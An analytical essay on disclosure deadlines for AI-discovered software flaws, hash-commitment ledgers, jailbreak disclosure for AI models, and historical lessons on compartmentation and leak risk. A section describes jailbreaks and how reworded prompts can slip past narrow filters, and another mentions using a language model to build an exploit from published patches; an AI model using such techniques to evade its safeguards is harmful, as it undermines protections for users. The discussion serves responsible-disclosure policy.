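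Anthropic usually accepts the maintainer's severity rating when the two disagree, so a maintainer could gain 15 days by rating a high-severity flaw as medium. Honest disagreement seems to be a smaller problem. On Anthropic's public dashboard, Claude and outside security firms had both rated 1,868 findings. The dashboard's figures imply that the two ratings fell on opposite sides of the line between high and medium in 95 cases, or about 5%.

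### What shorter deadlines assume about attackers

Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery as models improve, in an announcement quoted by ITPro's *Companies will be given 30-day patch deadlines*, but the quoted passage gives no rate. Google says there are 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023, which probably overstates the change in risk. If people search the same software at random, each new report can match any earlier one, so the number of duplicates grows roughly with the square of the number of reports. About four times as many reports would then produce 15 times as many duplicates, while the chance that someone else finds a given flaw would rise only about fourfold.

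Applied to the higher of the 2017 estimates, a fourfold rise would leave about 93% of flaws secret after 30 days and 80% after 90, under the constant-rate survival model. Suppose every outsider who finds a flaw is an attacker, and that with a 90-day deadline vendors would fix all their flaws on the last day. Out of 100 flaws, attackers would find about 20 before the repair. With a 30-day deadline they would find about 7, but they would also get every flaw still unfixed when the finder published it. The shorter deadline would give attackers more flaws in total if vendors left more than about 14 of the 100 unfixed on day 30.

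So the argument for 30 days depends at least as much on how quickly vendors can repair flaws as on rediscovery. It would be stronger if rediscovery had risen by much more than fourfold, and some cases suggest it has for certain flaws. The Decoder reports that the researcher Himanshu Anand told an online shop in April 2026 that people could complete purchases without paying, and that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. Even a 30-day window would have been far too long for a flaw called Dirty Frag. Another researcher, Hyunwoo Kim, agreed a five-day embargo on it with the organisations that distribute Linux so that they could prepare patches. Outsiders who had found the same class of flaw published it within hours, before any distributor had a patch, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within a day.

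The two companies also disagree about waiting after a patch. Anthropic waits 30 days so that users can install it, while Project Zero considers such a wait pointless. Anand used a language model to turn published security fixes for React, a widely used web framework, into a working exploit in 30 minutes. Project Zero's argument is strongest for open-source software, which Anthropic mainly studies, because patches are easiest to read there. The wait may still stop unskilled attackers from copying a finished explanation, but this benefit will shrink as models improve.

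### What they assume about maintainers

Large companies can probably meet a shorter deadline. In a post on Chrome's security, Google describes separate sets of AI agents that propose fixes, criticise them and write tests before a human developer reviews the result. The system produces candidate fixes for most of the browser's flaws, and the tests alone can save weeks of a developer's time.

Volunteers have less help. In a message to an open-source security mailing list, quoted in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Walton, 2026), Jeremy Stanley described a seemingly unending flood of reports from people searching for flaws with language models, though he also saw maintainers using such tools to write fixes. Responding to Project Zero's change, the researcher Marcus Hutchins warned that maintainers would eventually "burn out and give up". In June 2026 the Linux Foundation and about 20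 founding members, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, launched Akrites, which *Policy Pulse* (2026) describes as a shared security response team for critical open-source projects.

In May, Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, well within 30 days. At that point, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported to them. The average probably covers only finished repairs, which would leave out slow repairs still under way. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

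Anthropic now tries to agree on a pace with a project before sending it many reports. This is considerate, but it moves the delay to before the disclosure clock starts. If Anthropic holds a report for three months and then sets a 30-day window, the flaw stays secret for four months.

### Reports and repairs by November 2026

Anthropic (2026) tracks this backlog on a dashboard of flaws that its models have found in open-source software. The figures below are for 2 November.

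| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by external security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Known to be patched | 629 |

External firms had checked only 1,862 of the reported flaws. Anthropic skipped that stage for the other 3,225 and sent them directly to maintainers, so some of these may be false alarms. A candidate is any distinct crash or suspected flaw, and many of the unreviewed candidates may be harmless or duplicates.

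Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws. The rest can't all be counted as failures, because many of the disclosure windows were still open and Anthropic can miss a patch released without a public notice. Users also may not have installed the patches that were released.

Older reports give a better idea of how well the 90-day deadline worked. Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws by the time the dashboard opened on 22 May, according to Garrity, and the 90-day window for all of them had closed by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches were for flaws in that group, maintainers would have fixed only 39% of them by November. Most of these reports were unreviewed, so the share among real flaws may be higher. But it would come near the 97.7% that Project Zero once achieved only if there were a great many false alarms, duplicates and uncounted patches.

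The backlog has also grown. Between May and November, Claude produced about 15,000 new candidates, while the number reported to maintainers rose by about 3,500. Anthropic says human review is the slowest step, and a shorter disclosure window won't speed it up.

Anthropic has not always enforced its deadline either. In June, Garrity counted ten findings that were still unpublished after 90 days and 168 more that were due to reach 90 days within a month. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days for overdue serious flaws. ITHome's *AI 找漏洞太快* reports that the company plans to start publishing those still unfixed on 1 January 2027. A company that knows of thousands of flaws in volunteers' code has good reason to hesitate, since publishing them all on time would endanger many users. But maintainers may take the next deadline less seriously if the last one passed without consequences.

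### What a hash commitment proves

Anthropic's dashboard includes a public ledger of 7,349 hash commitments for findings the company has reported or plans to report. The flaw behind a ledger entry can still be secret, though VulnCheck called the entries public findings.

A SHA-3-512 fingerprint of the hidden text is 512 bits long and usually written as 128 letters and digits. Suppose a finder writes "The flaw is on line 412 of login.c" and publishes only the fingerprint of that sentence. Nobody can run the calculation backwards to recover the sentence. When the finder reveals it two months later, anyone can compute the fingerprint again and compare. If the finder had changed 412 to 413, the new fingerprint would look completely different. A match shows that the finder had this exact text when the fingerprint was published.

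But the sentence is too easy to guess. An attacker who suspects login.c could compute the fingerprint for line 1, line 2 and so on, and an ordinary computer would reach line 412 in a fraction of a second. To prevent this, the finder should add a long random string to the sentence before computing the fingerprint, and reveal both later. With 128 random bits, the attacker would have to try about 10³⁸ strings for each possible line, which no computer can do.

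Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) lists what goes into each of its hashes, including the project, the location of the flaw, a description, the steps to reproduce it and a fingerprint of the code that demonstrates it. The list doesn't include a separate random value, which would stop people from guessing the text and checking their guess against the hash. The full text is probably long and unpredictable enough to prevent this, but adding a random value would remove the doubt with almost no extra work.

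The "date committed" in each ledger entry comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the date when the company computed or first listed the hash. An entry dated 1 August that first appeared on 2 November would prove only that the text existed by 2 November. To confirm an earlier date, an outsider would need a copy of the ledger saved at the time or a timestamp from an independent service.

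Publishing a hash also doesn't force anyone to reveal the text. If Anthropic never published a finding, outsiders would have only an old hash. Anthropic says it never removes a hash, so outsiders could at least count the entries whose text is still secret and ask why. They would miss any findings that were never entered in the ledger. If Anthropic withdraws a finding before revealing it, the entry keeps only the hash, the date and a mark.

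Hashes are better at preventing a company from rewriting its findings than from hiding them. Project Zero's early notices are more useful than hashes to companies that depend on a flawed product, because the notices name the product and the date the details are due.

### Jailbreaks and other flaws in models

AI models also have flaws, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts or techniques that get a model to produce material its safeguards should block. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued that model developers need a process, like the one for software, for telling each other about significant risks and ways to reduce them. Anthropic's *Expanding Our Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2024) offered invited researchers up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across a wide range of topics. The researchers would attack unreleased safeguards and report privately,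 but the announcement gave no date for publishing their findings.

Some of the software method applies easily to AI models. When a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can change the safeguards for every user at once. There is no patch gap, so a finder has little reason to wait another 30 days after a repair. If a jailbreak may work on several companies' models, the finder should tell all of those companies before publishing. Anthropic already has a similar rule for software flaws that affect many projects.

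A repair is harder to define for an AI model than for ordinary software. A programmer can often remove a software flaw by correcting a few lines. A developer who retrains a model or adds a filter may block the reported prompt while a reworded version still works. If secrecy ended only after a patch, the developer and the finder could keep arguing about whether the problem was fixed. Project Zero's approach would avoid this, because its deadline arrives whether or not they agree.

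At the disclosure deadline, a developer could also report how well its repair worked. Anthropic's programme defined a universal jailbreak as an attack that could get the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions. A developer could test the attack, and reworded versions of it, on the same questions before and after the repair. It could then publish the general type of attack and both success rates, and withhold the exact prompts for a further fixed period if they still worked. Outsiders would learn how much protection remained without receiving a ready-made attack.

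A deadline puts useful pressure on a developer only if the developer can do something in time. If nobody knows how to stop a jailbreak reliably, the developer can still watch for accounts that use it, or restrict access to the model until the safeguards improve. Restricting access is expensive, so the developer may well prefer a narrow filter that stops only the reported prompt. Testing reworded versions of the prompt would make such a filter harder to pass off as a repair.

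Open-weight models are the hardest case, because no patch will reach every downloaded copy. As with elicitation methods, a short delay in disclosure could still help other companies test their own models, but it would have to end on a fixed date.

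## Compartments and the need to know

A developer that withholds a finding for 30 or 90 days has to decide which of its employees may see it in the meantime. Under the need-to-know rule alone, each person who knows the secret makes that decision whenever a colleague asks about it. With a compartment, one person makes the decision and keeps a list of who has access.

### How a compartment works

Suppose a model finds a way to log in to a widely used banking program without a password. The developer gives the finding a codeword that reveals nothing, such as Harbour, and writes down what Harbour covers: the flaw, the prompts that led to it, the exploit and the test logs. A controller, usually someone senior on the project, decides who may join, and each new member needs a reason connected to their work. The controller briefs them on what is secret and whom they may discuss it with, and they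 sign an agreement before they see anything. The developer then records which files they open and copy. When their task ends, the controller closes their access, collects their copies and reminds them that the agreement still applies. They will remember what they read, so removal mainly keeps them from learning more.

US intelligence agencies protect sensitive compartmented information (SCI) this way. It mostly concerns the sources and methods behind intelligence, such as an informant's identity or a satellite's abilities. Officials call adding someone to the list "reading in". People on the list can normally read the material only in a specially approved room.

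Special access programs apply similar controls to new weapons and military operations, among other things, and some programs' existence is secret. Obama's 2009 order allows only a few senior officials to create one. Unless a statute requires the program, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the ordinary rules for its classification level are not enough. The number of people with access should be reasonably small, and the agency must check every year that the program still qualifies.

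The Allies kept a list of this kind before the Normandy landings of June 1944. Officers who knew where or when the invasion would happen were on the BIGOT list, and planners stamped the same codeword on the documents. On 28 April, German torpedo boats attacked a convoy rehearsing the landings off the Devon coast and killed hundreds of American servicemen. Ten officers on the list were missing, and if the Germans had captured even one of them alive, they might have learned the plan. Searchers eventually recovered all ten bodies, and the invasion went ahead. Because of the list, commanders knew whose capture would matter and when they could stop looking. If an employee of an AI company loses a laptop, the company can work out what is at risk only if it has kept a similar record.

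### Groves's rule

General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project for the US Army, thought each worker should know "everything he needed to know to do his job and nothing else". The National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project* describes how he applied this rule. The project's regulations put staff into small teams and forbade them to inspect or discuss each other's work. Managers divided up blueprints so no single reader could work out a plant's purpose, and ordered raw materials from several suppliers for the same reason. Officials gave workers at one uranium plant a plausible but false account of what they were making.

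High rank did not entitle officials to know about the Manhattan Project. But by early 1944 the project needed at least $600 million for the next fiscal year, and Roosevelt had officials brief the leaders of both parties in Congress. Three members of the House and four senators learned about the bomb that year. Most of the others accepted the spending because their leaders assured them the work was essential.

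Groves also limited what the laboratories could share with one another. In June 1943 he agreed on rules with Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago, and Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. The two sites could share information only if it would help the work at both. Only named people could exchange it, and they had to avoid certain subjects, including the production reactors and the timetable. For the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to travel to Chicago.

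Such terms cover only the connections that somebody has foreseen. Ten compartments form 45 possible pairs and twenty form 190, so nobody could write detailed terms for every pair in a large project. Oppenheimer insisted on running Los Alamos as, in effect, one large compartment for its scientists. According to the Nuclear Museum, he considered weekly colloquia essential for solving difficult problems, and this openness among the senior scientists stayed "inside the fence". The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy* adds that they wore white badges, which admitted them to his talks on the project's progress. Construction workers and junior engineers wore red or blue ones.

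The exception was probably a smaller concession by Groves than it seems. *Groves and the Scientists* (Goldberg 1995) notes that Groves regarded the scientists' contribution as crucial but only one of many components. Tens of thousands of other people built and ran factories, where a manager could more easily decide in advance what each person needed to know.

Narrow access could slow even routine work, though. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalled taking over a group of young soldiers who fed punched cards into calculating machines without knowing what the numbers meant. They had finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to tell them what they were working on, and by Feynman's account they finished nine problems in the next three months. The change of supervisor probably explains part of the speedup, since Feynman's predecessor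 had become absorbed in playing with the machines.

### The hazard at Oak Ridge

At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, the project separated out uranium-235, the explosive form of uranium. The staff kept getting the measurements wrong, so the physicist Emilio Segrè insisted on going there from Los Alamos, although Army officials wanted to keep Los Alamos information in one place. Feynman recounted that Segrè saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and learned that they planned to handle the purified material the same way.

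If enough uranium-235 comes together, a chain reaction starts and can release lethal radiation. The Army knew roughly how much a bomb needed and that the plant would never hold that much. But it didn't know that water slows neutrons, which makes them far more effective at splitting uranium, so a small fraction of that amount could be dangerous when dissolved in water.

Oppenheimer had two groups calculate safe limits and sent Feynman to inspect the plant. Segrè had noticed boxes of uranium stacked in one room but had missed more boxes on the other side of the same wall. Neutrons can pass through walls, so two stores that each looked safe might not be safe together. The fairly simple remedy was to add cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, to the solutions and keep the boxes further apart.

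An officer relayed instructions that Feynman should give the staff safety rules without explaining the physics. Feynman replied that the staff could not follow the rules without understanding them. He added, as Oppenheimer had told him to, that Los Alamos would not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless he could explain the physics. A colonel thought for five minutes and agreed. The staff then set up groups to do their own calculations and began redesigning the plants.

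Feynman told this story about 30 years later and may have embellished it. Secrecy was not the only cause of the danger. In a short history collected in Schlesser's *Nuclear Criticality Safety*, Hugh Paxton of Los Alamos wrote that engineers had to design the plants without guidance on safe quantities because the necessary experiments had to wait for enriched uranium and plutonium. Knowing the physics did not prevent every accident. Louis Slotin, who advised on the later Oak Ridge experiments, died after a component slipped during an experiment he was doing by hand. But scientists at Los Alamos already knew the basic fact about slow neutrons, and Groves's rule had kept it from the people handling the uranium.

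### The spies

Soviet agents got information out of three of the project's laboratories. From late 1942, employees at Berkeley passed information to members of the Communist Party, who gave it to the Soviet vice consul in San Francisco. In Chicago, a Soviet agent who was also a trained engineer had obtained considerable technical information by the time the FBI learned of him in April 1944. The laboratory dismissed the employees it suspected, but it did not get back the highly classified documents that one of them, a reserve officer, had kept. He took them to a military posting in northern Canada, where the project's security officers had them confiscated from his baggage.

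The most damaging spies were at Los Alamos, and counterintelligence officers did not find out about them until late summer 1945, after the war. David Greenglass, an Army machinist, gave the Soviet Union rough sketches related to the parts he helped make, but his narrow job limited what he could betray. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, worked on the theory of the plutonium bomb and gave the Soviets a detailed account of its design. Groves's rule allowed Fuchs to have most of the information he knew because he needed it for his work.

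Fuchs may have learned more from the colloquia than his own task required, but cancelling them would probably not have kept the design from him and might have delayed the bomb. Groves made a similar trade-off in deciding whom to admit. In July 1943 he ordered that Oppenheimer receive a clearance despite his past Communist associations, because he was "absolutely essential to the project".

The project's leaders found no evidence of German or Japanese espionage, so as far as anyone knows, the system kept out the enemies it was mainly meant for. But the leaders also failed to notice the spies at Los Alamos during the war, which makes their finding less reassuring.

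### Errors that nobody is there to catch

Leaks attract more attention, but the main danger of a compartment is undetected error, because the person who would notice a mistake may not have access. *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification*, a guide chapter for people who classify US nuclear information, explains that specialists anywhere in the world can criticise an open scientific paper, while a secret report has few readers, and possibly none with the right expertise. The need-to-know rule also separates colleagues with the same clearance. In open laboratories, new ideas often arrive through one well-connected researcher, but under compartmentation that person may not hear about the problem a team needs help with.

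The chapter gives an example from the British navy, which in 1912 and 1913 chose a system for aiming its ships' guns. Secrecy surrounded both the competing systems and the selection, and the navy picked an inferior one that, according to the chapter, harmed it severely at the Battle of Jutland. Historians disagree about how much the choice mattered there.

Szilard, who had campaigned for secrecy in 1939, later told Congress that compartments had delayed the bomb by 18 months. He said scientists had failed to realise that they could produce enough uranium-235 because "the two two's were in a different compartment". This was one critic's estimate, and Szilard also claimed that important matters gradually leaked between compartments, which would have reduced the delay. Edward Condon, another physicist, objected so strongly to the restrictions that he left Los Alamos after about a month. James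 Franck conceded in September 1945 that the Army had been right to be strict, but thought the project had wasted talent and lost valuable time.

Groves admitted in 1946 that secrecy might sometimes prevent scientists from doing their best work, though he thought military security mattered more. His project also had an unusual advantage. As *Some Adverse Impacts of Classification* points out, it employed most of the world's leading experts in the field, so the people best able to find mistakes were at least part of the project.

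A single AI company is in a weaker position, since many of the people who understand viruses, encryption or hospital systems work elsewhere. Even its own staff can miss the obvious when they are in separate compartments. For example, one team might find that a model suddenly scores much better on a test about dangerous viruses, without knowing that another team trained it on documents containing the answers. The company might then restrict the model because of an ability it doesn't have. It would be worse for a team to approve a model for release without knowing that colleagues had found a better way to bring out its hacking skills.

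### Compartments inside AI companies

Outsiders know little about how AI companies divide up their secrets, and much of what they know comes from the companies themselves. In May 2025, when Anthropic introduced stricter protections with Claude Opus 4, it said that two people had to authorise access to the weights. It had also begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that held them. Because the weights are a very large file, a slow connection gives security staff more time to notice a theft.

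Google stated in documentation for its Gemini 2.5 model that it had aligned its security with level 2 of a scale that RAND published in 2024. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) explains that the scale has five levels, from a first that should deter amateurs to a fifth that should withstand the world's most capable attackers, with measures comparable to those that protect nuclear weapons. RAND expects protection against insiders only at level 3 and above, so Google was not claiming that it could stop a determined employee. RAND also recommended that developers keep model weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and give fewer people access to them.

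The best description of compartments for methods comes from a July 2025 *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had been using a practice called "tenting". While the company was developing its o1 model under the codename Strawberry, staff had to check that a colleague was also in the Strawberry tent before discussing the model in shared parts of the office. A person familiar with the arrangement told the newspaper that people at first had access to either everything or nothing. OpenAI later began giving them access to some projects and not others.

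Two other incidents suggest why companies might want such divisions. In 2024 *The New York Times* revealed that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal communications the year before and obtained information about how its researchers design models. Guarding the weights would not have prevented this, because employees had been discussing the methods elsewhere. AI Frontiers also reports that a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models in July 2025. Separate credentials for each model would have made the leak less serious.

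Developers have published much less about which employees may read the results of dangerous capability tests. A sensible arrangement would have a separate access list for each part of a finding. The engineers who run the servers need access to the weights but not the exploits. Testers need to query the model but not to copy it, and someone writing a patch may need only the description of one flaw. Methods are harder to contain because people carry them in their heads, as RAND's later study of algorithmic insights found.

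Strict separation also has drawbacks for the company. AI Frontiers warns that completely isolated networks could slow development and put off researchers used to an open culture. Seitz's task force had already found in 1970 that weapons laboratories doing highly classified work had increasing difficulty recruiting the most brilliant people.

### A standing right of entry for safety staff

A rule that admits only people with a demonstrated need will tend to keep out those who would have discovered the need. Safety staff look for dangers that other teams have missed, so they often can't give a specific reason for entering a compartment, and the controller may not see one either. Nobody at Oak Ridge knew that slow neutrons mattered, so nobody there asked Los Alamos about them.

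*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes reporting and oversight rules for a hypothetical US government project to build AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. Technical teams would report dangerous capabilities to the project's leaders and to two groups outside the chain of development, an internal audit team and a team that estimates risk. An oversight board would have the same access to data centres, information and personnel as contractors working on site. Any member of the technical staff could object anonymously through a protected channel, with a representative speaking for them. Nobody has tried this combination in an AI project.

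A person with the right to enter every compartment is an ideal target for a spy, and could do more damage than Fuchs did. Giving that right to a whole safety department would also undo much of the separation. It seems better to give it to two or three named reviewers, record every visit, and let other safety staff apply for entry like anyone else. The reviewers would need an index of all the compartments and their controllers, since they can't ask to enter one they have never heard of. They should usually see the test results and a description of the danger, but would seldom need the weights or a working exploit.

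A controller should be able to object to a visit but not block it. Reviewers also need standing permission to warn people outside the compartment. Segrè had seen the danger at Oak Ridge himself, but Feynman still needed a colonel's approval to explain it to the people who worked there. If a reviewer learns that another team is giving a model internet access without knowing how well the model can break into computers, the reviewer should be able to tell that team enough to persuade it to stop, without first asking the controller.

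## What happens as the access list grows

A compartment's controller decides whether to admit people one at a time, and each new member adds risk in three ways. The member may lose a laptop or have a password stolen. They may disclose the secret because they believe the public ought to know. Their employer may use contractors who can reach the material without being on the list. But the new member may also repair something that nobody else could.

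### Accidents and thefts

Suppose each person on the list has the same small chance p of leaking the secret in a year, whatever the others do. Over a very short time dt, the chance that one person does not leak is 1 − p·dt. The chance that none of N people leaks is that number multiplied by itself N times, which is very nearly 1 − pN·dt. The list therefore behaves like the radioactive atom in the survival formula, with a rate of pN per year, and the chance that the secret has leaked by time t is

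1 − exp(−pNt)

The table uses a p of 0.1% a year, or one leak a year for every thousand people. This is an assumption for illustration.

| People on the list | Leak within 30 days | Leak within 90 days | Leak within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.4% | 1.2% | 5% |
| 500 | 4% | 12% | 39% |
| 5,000 | 34% | 71% | 99% |

When the list is short, ten times as many people means nearly ten times the risk of a leak. The risk depends only on the number of people multiplied by how long they must keep the secret. Sharing a secret with 5,000 people for 30 days is as risky as sharing it with about 1,670 people for 90 days, so a developer that shortens an embargo can tell more people without increasing the risk.

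For a small group, leaks may matter less than rediscovery. If outsiders have a 50% chance of rediscovering a finding each year, it has an 84% chance of staying secret for 90 days even if nobody on the list leaks it. Adding the leak risk from 50 people lowers this only to 83%. Leaks become the larger danger once the list passes about 690 people. A developer with a short list would probably gain more by speeding up repairs than by removing names.

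Suppose the developer splits the 5,000 people into ten compartments of 500, each holding a tenth of the material. The chance that something leaks within 90 days is still 71%, because the same 5,000 people can make the same mistakes. But each tenth has only about a 12% chance of leaking, so on average the developer loses about 12% of the material. Without compartments, it would have a 71% chance of losing everything.

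How much compartmentation helps depends on what an attacker can do with one fragment. If an attack needs all ten, every one has to leak, and the chance of that is less than one in a billion. If each fragment is a working exploit for a different program, compartmentation doesn't change the chance of some damage, but it usually reduces the amount. The calculation assumes that nobody belongs to more than one compartment. An administrator who runs the server holding all ten fragments can leak them all at once.

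People also differ in how likely they are to leak. The list's total leak rate is the sum of everyone's individual rates, so one careless person with a 5% chance of leaking in a year adds about as much risk as fifty people with a 0.1% chance each.

### Estimates of the leak rate

Few people have tried to measure p. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) tests whether a very large conspiracy, such as a faked moon landing, could have stayed secret. It assumes that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time each of three real scandals came out, and calculates a minimum p from that assumption.

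| Scandal | People, by Grimes's count | Years until exposure | Minimum p per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, the US National Security Agency's internet surveillance programme | 30,000 | 6 | 0.0004% |
| The Tuskegee study, which withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis | 6,700 | 25 | 0.0004% |
| Unsound forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.025% |

If 5,000 people have access for 90 days, the chance of a leak is 0.5% at the lowest of these rates and 26% at the highest. The assumed rate of 0.1% is four times the highest rate and almost 250 times the lowest.

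Grimes chose figures that favoured the conspirators. For PRISM he counted the agency's entire staff, though he acknowledged that far fewer people probably knew about the programme. If only 300 did, the minimum p would be a hundred times higher, at about 0.04%.

Hagen (2022) objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that all three secrets behind Grimes's estimate came out. Including secrets that never came out would lower the estimate, but nobody can count them. Grimes had acknowledged this possible bias, though he thought his generous staff counts more than made up for it. Neither author has the data to settle the matter.

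A reader of the journal, nmrqip, also pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (2016) that Grimes had used a formula for a fixed rate in cases where the number of conspirators shrank over time. His graphs showed the chance of exposure falling in later years, which is impossible because a secret that has come out can't become secret again. Grimes fixed the formula in *Correction* (2016), and his results for groups of constant size did not change. Another reader objected that three values, one of them more than 50 times the other two, could not support any general estimate. Grimes reused the lowest value in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (2021) without adding new cases.

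His formula also understates the risk for large groups. It uses the chance that at least one person leaks in a year as the yearly rate of leaks, so the rate can never exceed one. With 5,000 people and a p of 0.1%, five leaks a year are expected, but his formula uses a rate of just under one. It therefore gives a 22% chance of a leak within 90 days, when the correct figure is 71%.

For an AI developer, the more serious problem is that each of these scandals came out because someone objected to what an institution was doing, not because of an accident or theft. Hagen quotes the philosopher M Dentith, who argues that the people who exposed the scandals were not conspirators themselves. They had come across the wrongdoing through their work. Grimes's p therefore measures how often people inside an institution expose its wrongdoing. Engineers asked to keep quiet about a browser flaw for 30 days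 have much less to object to, but they can leak it by accident as easily as anyone, for example by losing a laptop.

### Disclosure on principle

A person can also disclose a secret deliberately while trying to do the right thing. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed why this becomes more likely as a group grows, even if every member is well-meaning and unbiased.

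Suppose that publishing a finding early would do more harm than good. The people on the list can't observe this directly, so each forms an estimate. Some estimates are too pessimistic and some are too optimistic. Anyone whose estimate is optimistic enough will publish, and a single publication reveals the secret to everyone. If each of N people has a probability q of making that mistake, the chance that at least one of them publishes is

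1 − (1 − q)^N

If each person on the access list has an independent 5% chance of disclosing the capability, the chance that at least one does is 40% for ten people and 92% for fifty. Bostrom and colleagues called this the unilateralist's curse. The person most optimistic about disclosure decides the outcome, and in a larger group that person is likely to be further from the truth, even though the group's average judgement tends to be better.

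The probability q depends on how harmful publication would be. In one of the paper's examples, people's errors follow a bell curve, and the harm equals one standard deviation of those errors. Each person then has about a 16% chance of wrongly thinking publication worthwhile, and among four people the chance that at least one makes this mistake is about 50%. If the harm were twice as large, each person's chance would fall to about 2%, and it would take about 30 people for the group's chance to reach 50%. Long lists are therefore most dangerous for findings whose publication would be only moderately harmful, because reasonable people are most likely to disagree about those.

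The formula assumes that people make their mistakes independently, but colleagues who have read and discussed the same briefing do not. If all fifty always reached the same decision, the chance of disclosure would be 5%, the same as for one person. If they formed five teams of ten, and everyone in a team always agreed, it would be about 23%. The 92% is therefore an upper limit for fifty people with a q of 5%.

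But q can change for everyone at once. If staff learn that their company has misled a regulator about a finding, many of them may reconsider keeping it secret on the same day. A change in circumstances may also lead someone to disclose a secret they have kept for months. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium might sustain a chain reaction and vowed to tell nobody. After war broke out, he thought the Germans were probably working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which helped start the British bomb project.

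If every member of the list can block publication, each added member also raises the chance that a flaw stays secret too long. Suppose ten people must all agree before a developer may reveal a flaw, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting. The flaw then has about a 40% chance of staying secret when it should come out. A developer that gave every Glasswing partner a veto would have fewer early disclosures but more late ones.

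Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. Members can pool their evidence, although with a secret of this kind they may disagree about whether to share it. They can also become more cautious as the group grows. Someone about to act alone should ask why nobody else has, since the most likely reason may be that their own estimate is the most optimistic. In the paper's example, a person in a group of two should act only if the benefit seems to exceed about half a standard deviation, and a person in a group of four only if it seems to exceed a full one.

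The third remedy is for members to keep their own opinions but leave the decision to an agreed authority. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas summed this up as "comply in action, defy in thought" in an earlier version (2013) of *The Unilateralist's Curse*. Even an arbitrary choice of authority, such as the tallest member, would remove the group's tendency to act too often, though it wouldn't protect anyone from that person's mistakes. They preferred to rely on existing laws and customs. For an AI finding, the authority could be a named reviewer who hears objections and can end the secrecy early.

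Critics doubt that the curse does much damage in practice. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, argues that people who acted without society's consent have mostly done good, and notes that Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle has little historical support. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* adds that the curse does not affect every group, since people who know about it can allow for it. Both criticisms are fair. The formula applies only when disclosure really would be harmful, and the people managing a secret are poorly placed to judge whether it would be.

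The Tuskegee study and the FBI scandal support the critics, because the people who exposed them ended serious abuses. Both whistleblowers had first complained internally. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the US Public Health Service, went to the press about Tuskegee after his managers failed to take his concerns seriously. Frederic Whitehurst wrote several hundred letters to his superiors at the FBI between 1992 and 1997. A developer can probably lower q more by answering such complaints than by warning staff about leaks, and if a complaint is justified, the developer also learns something it needed to know.

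### Intelligence sharing after 2001

The United States greatly widened access to its secrets after the attacks of 11 September 2001. By early 2000 the CIA had learned that one future hijacker held a US visa and another had flown to Los Angeles. Neither man went on a watchlist until August 2001. The commission that investigated the attacks concluded in 2004 that agencies guarded information too closely, and urged them to replace the "need to know" culture with a "need to share" one. Agencies put more of their reports on shared networks, where analysts could search other departments' material without asking for it.

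Three large disclosures followed. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, gave WikiLeaks about 250,000 diplomatic cables and hundreds of thousands of military reports. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor working for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists a large collection of documents about surveillance programs, including PRISM. From 2022 Jack Teixeira, a junior airman who maintained computer systems for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, posted intelligence reports in an online chat group, and they spread widely in April 2023.

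| Person | Who else had similar access | Apparent motive |
|---|---|---|
| Manning | Half a million to three million users of the military's Secret network, by press estimates | To start a public debate about the wars |
| Snowden | Some of the NSA's roughly 30,000 staff, and about 1,000 system administrators | To expose surveillance he thought wrong |
| Teixeira | No public count; over a million people held Top Secret clearances, but fewer had accounts on the network | To impress online friends |

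These pools are too rough for a precise test, but they show that no single p fits every list. If a million people each had a 0.1% chance of leaking in a year, the US would have about 1,000 such leaks a year. Three such leaks in the 14 years from 2010 to 2023 imply a rate of about one per five million people per year. That rate is too low for leaks in general, since it omits spying, small leaks to reporters and other large losses, such as the CIA hacking tools that WikiLeaks published in 2017. Most people with an account never open most of the documents they can access, so the number who have seen a given secret is usually far smaller than the pool.

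A secret is likely to leak if enough people know it, even if each of them is very trustworthy. If each person has a one-in-a-million chance of leaking it in a given year, the chance that at least one of a million people leaks it that year is 63%.

The three disclosures do not prove that wider sharing caused more leaks. Daniel Ellsberg gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, in 1971, even though only 15 copies existed. His disclosure fits the unilateralist's curse better than a model of random accidents. Teixeira's disclosure fits neither well, because he seems to have acted deliberately but not on principle.

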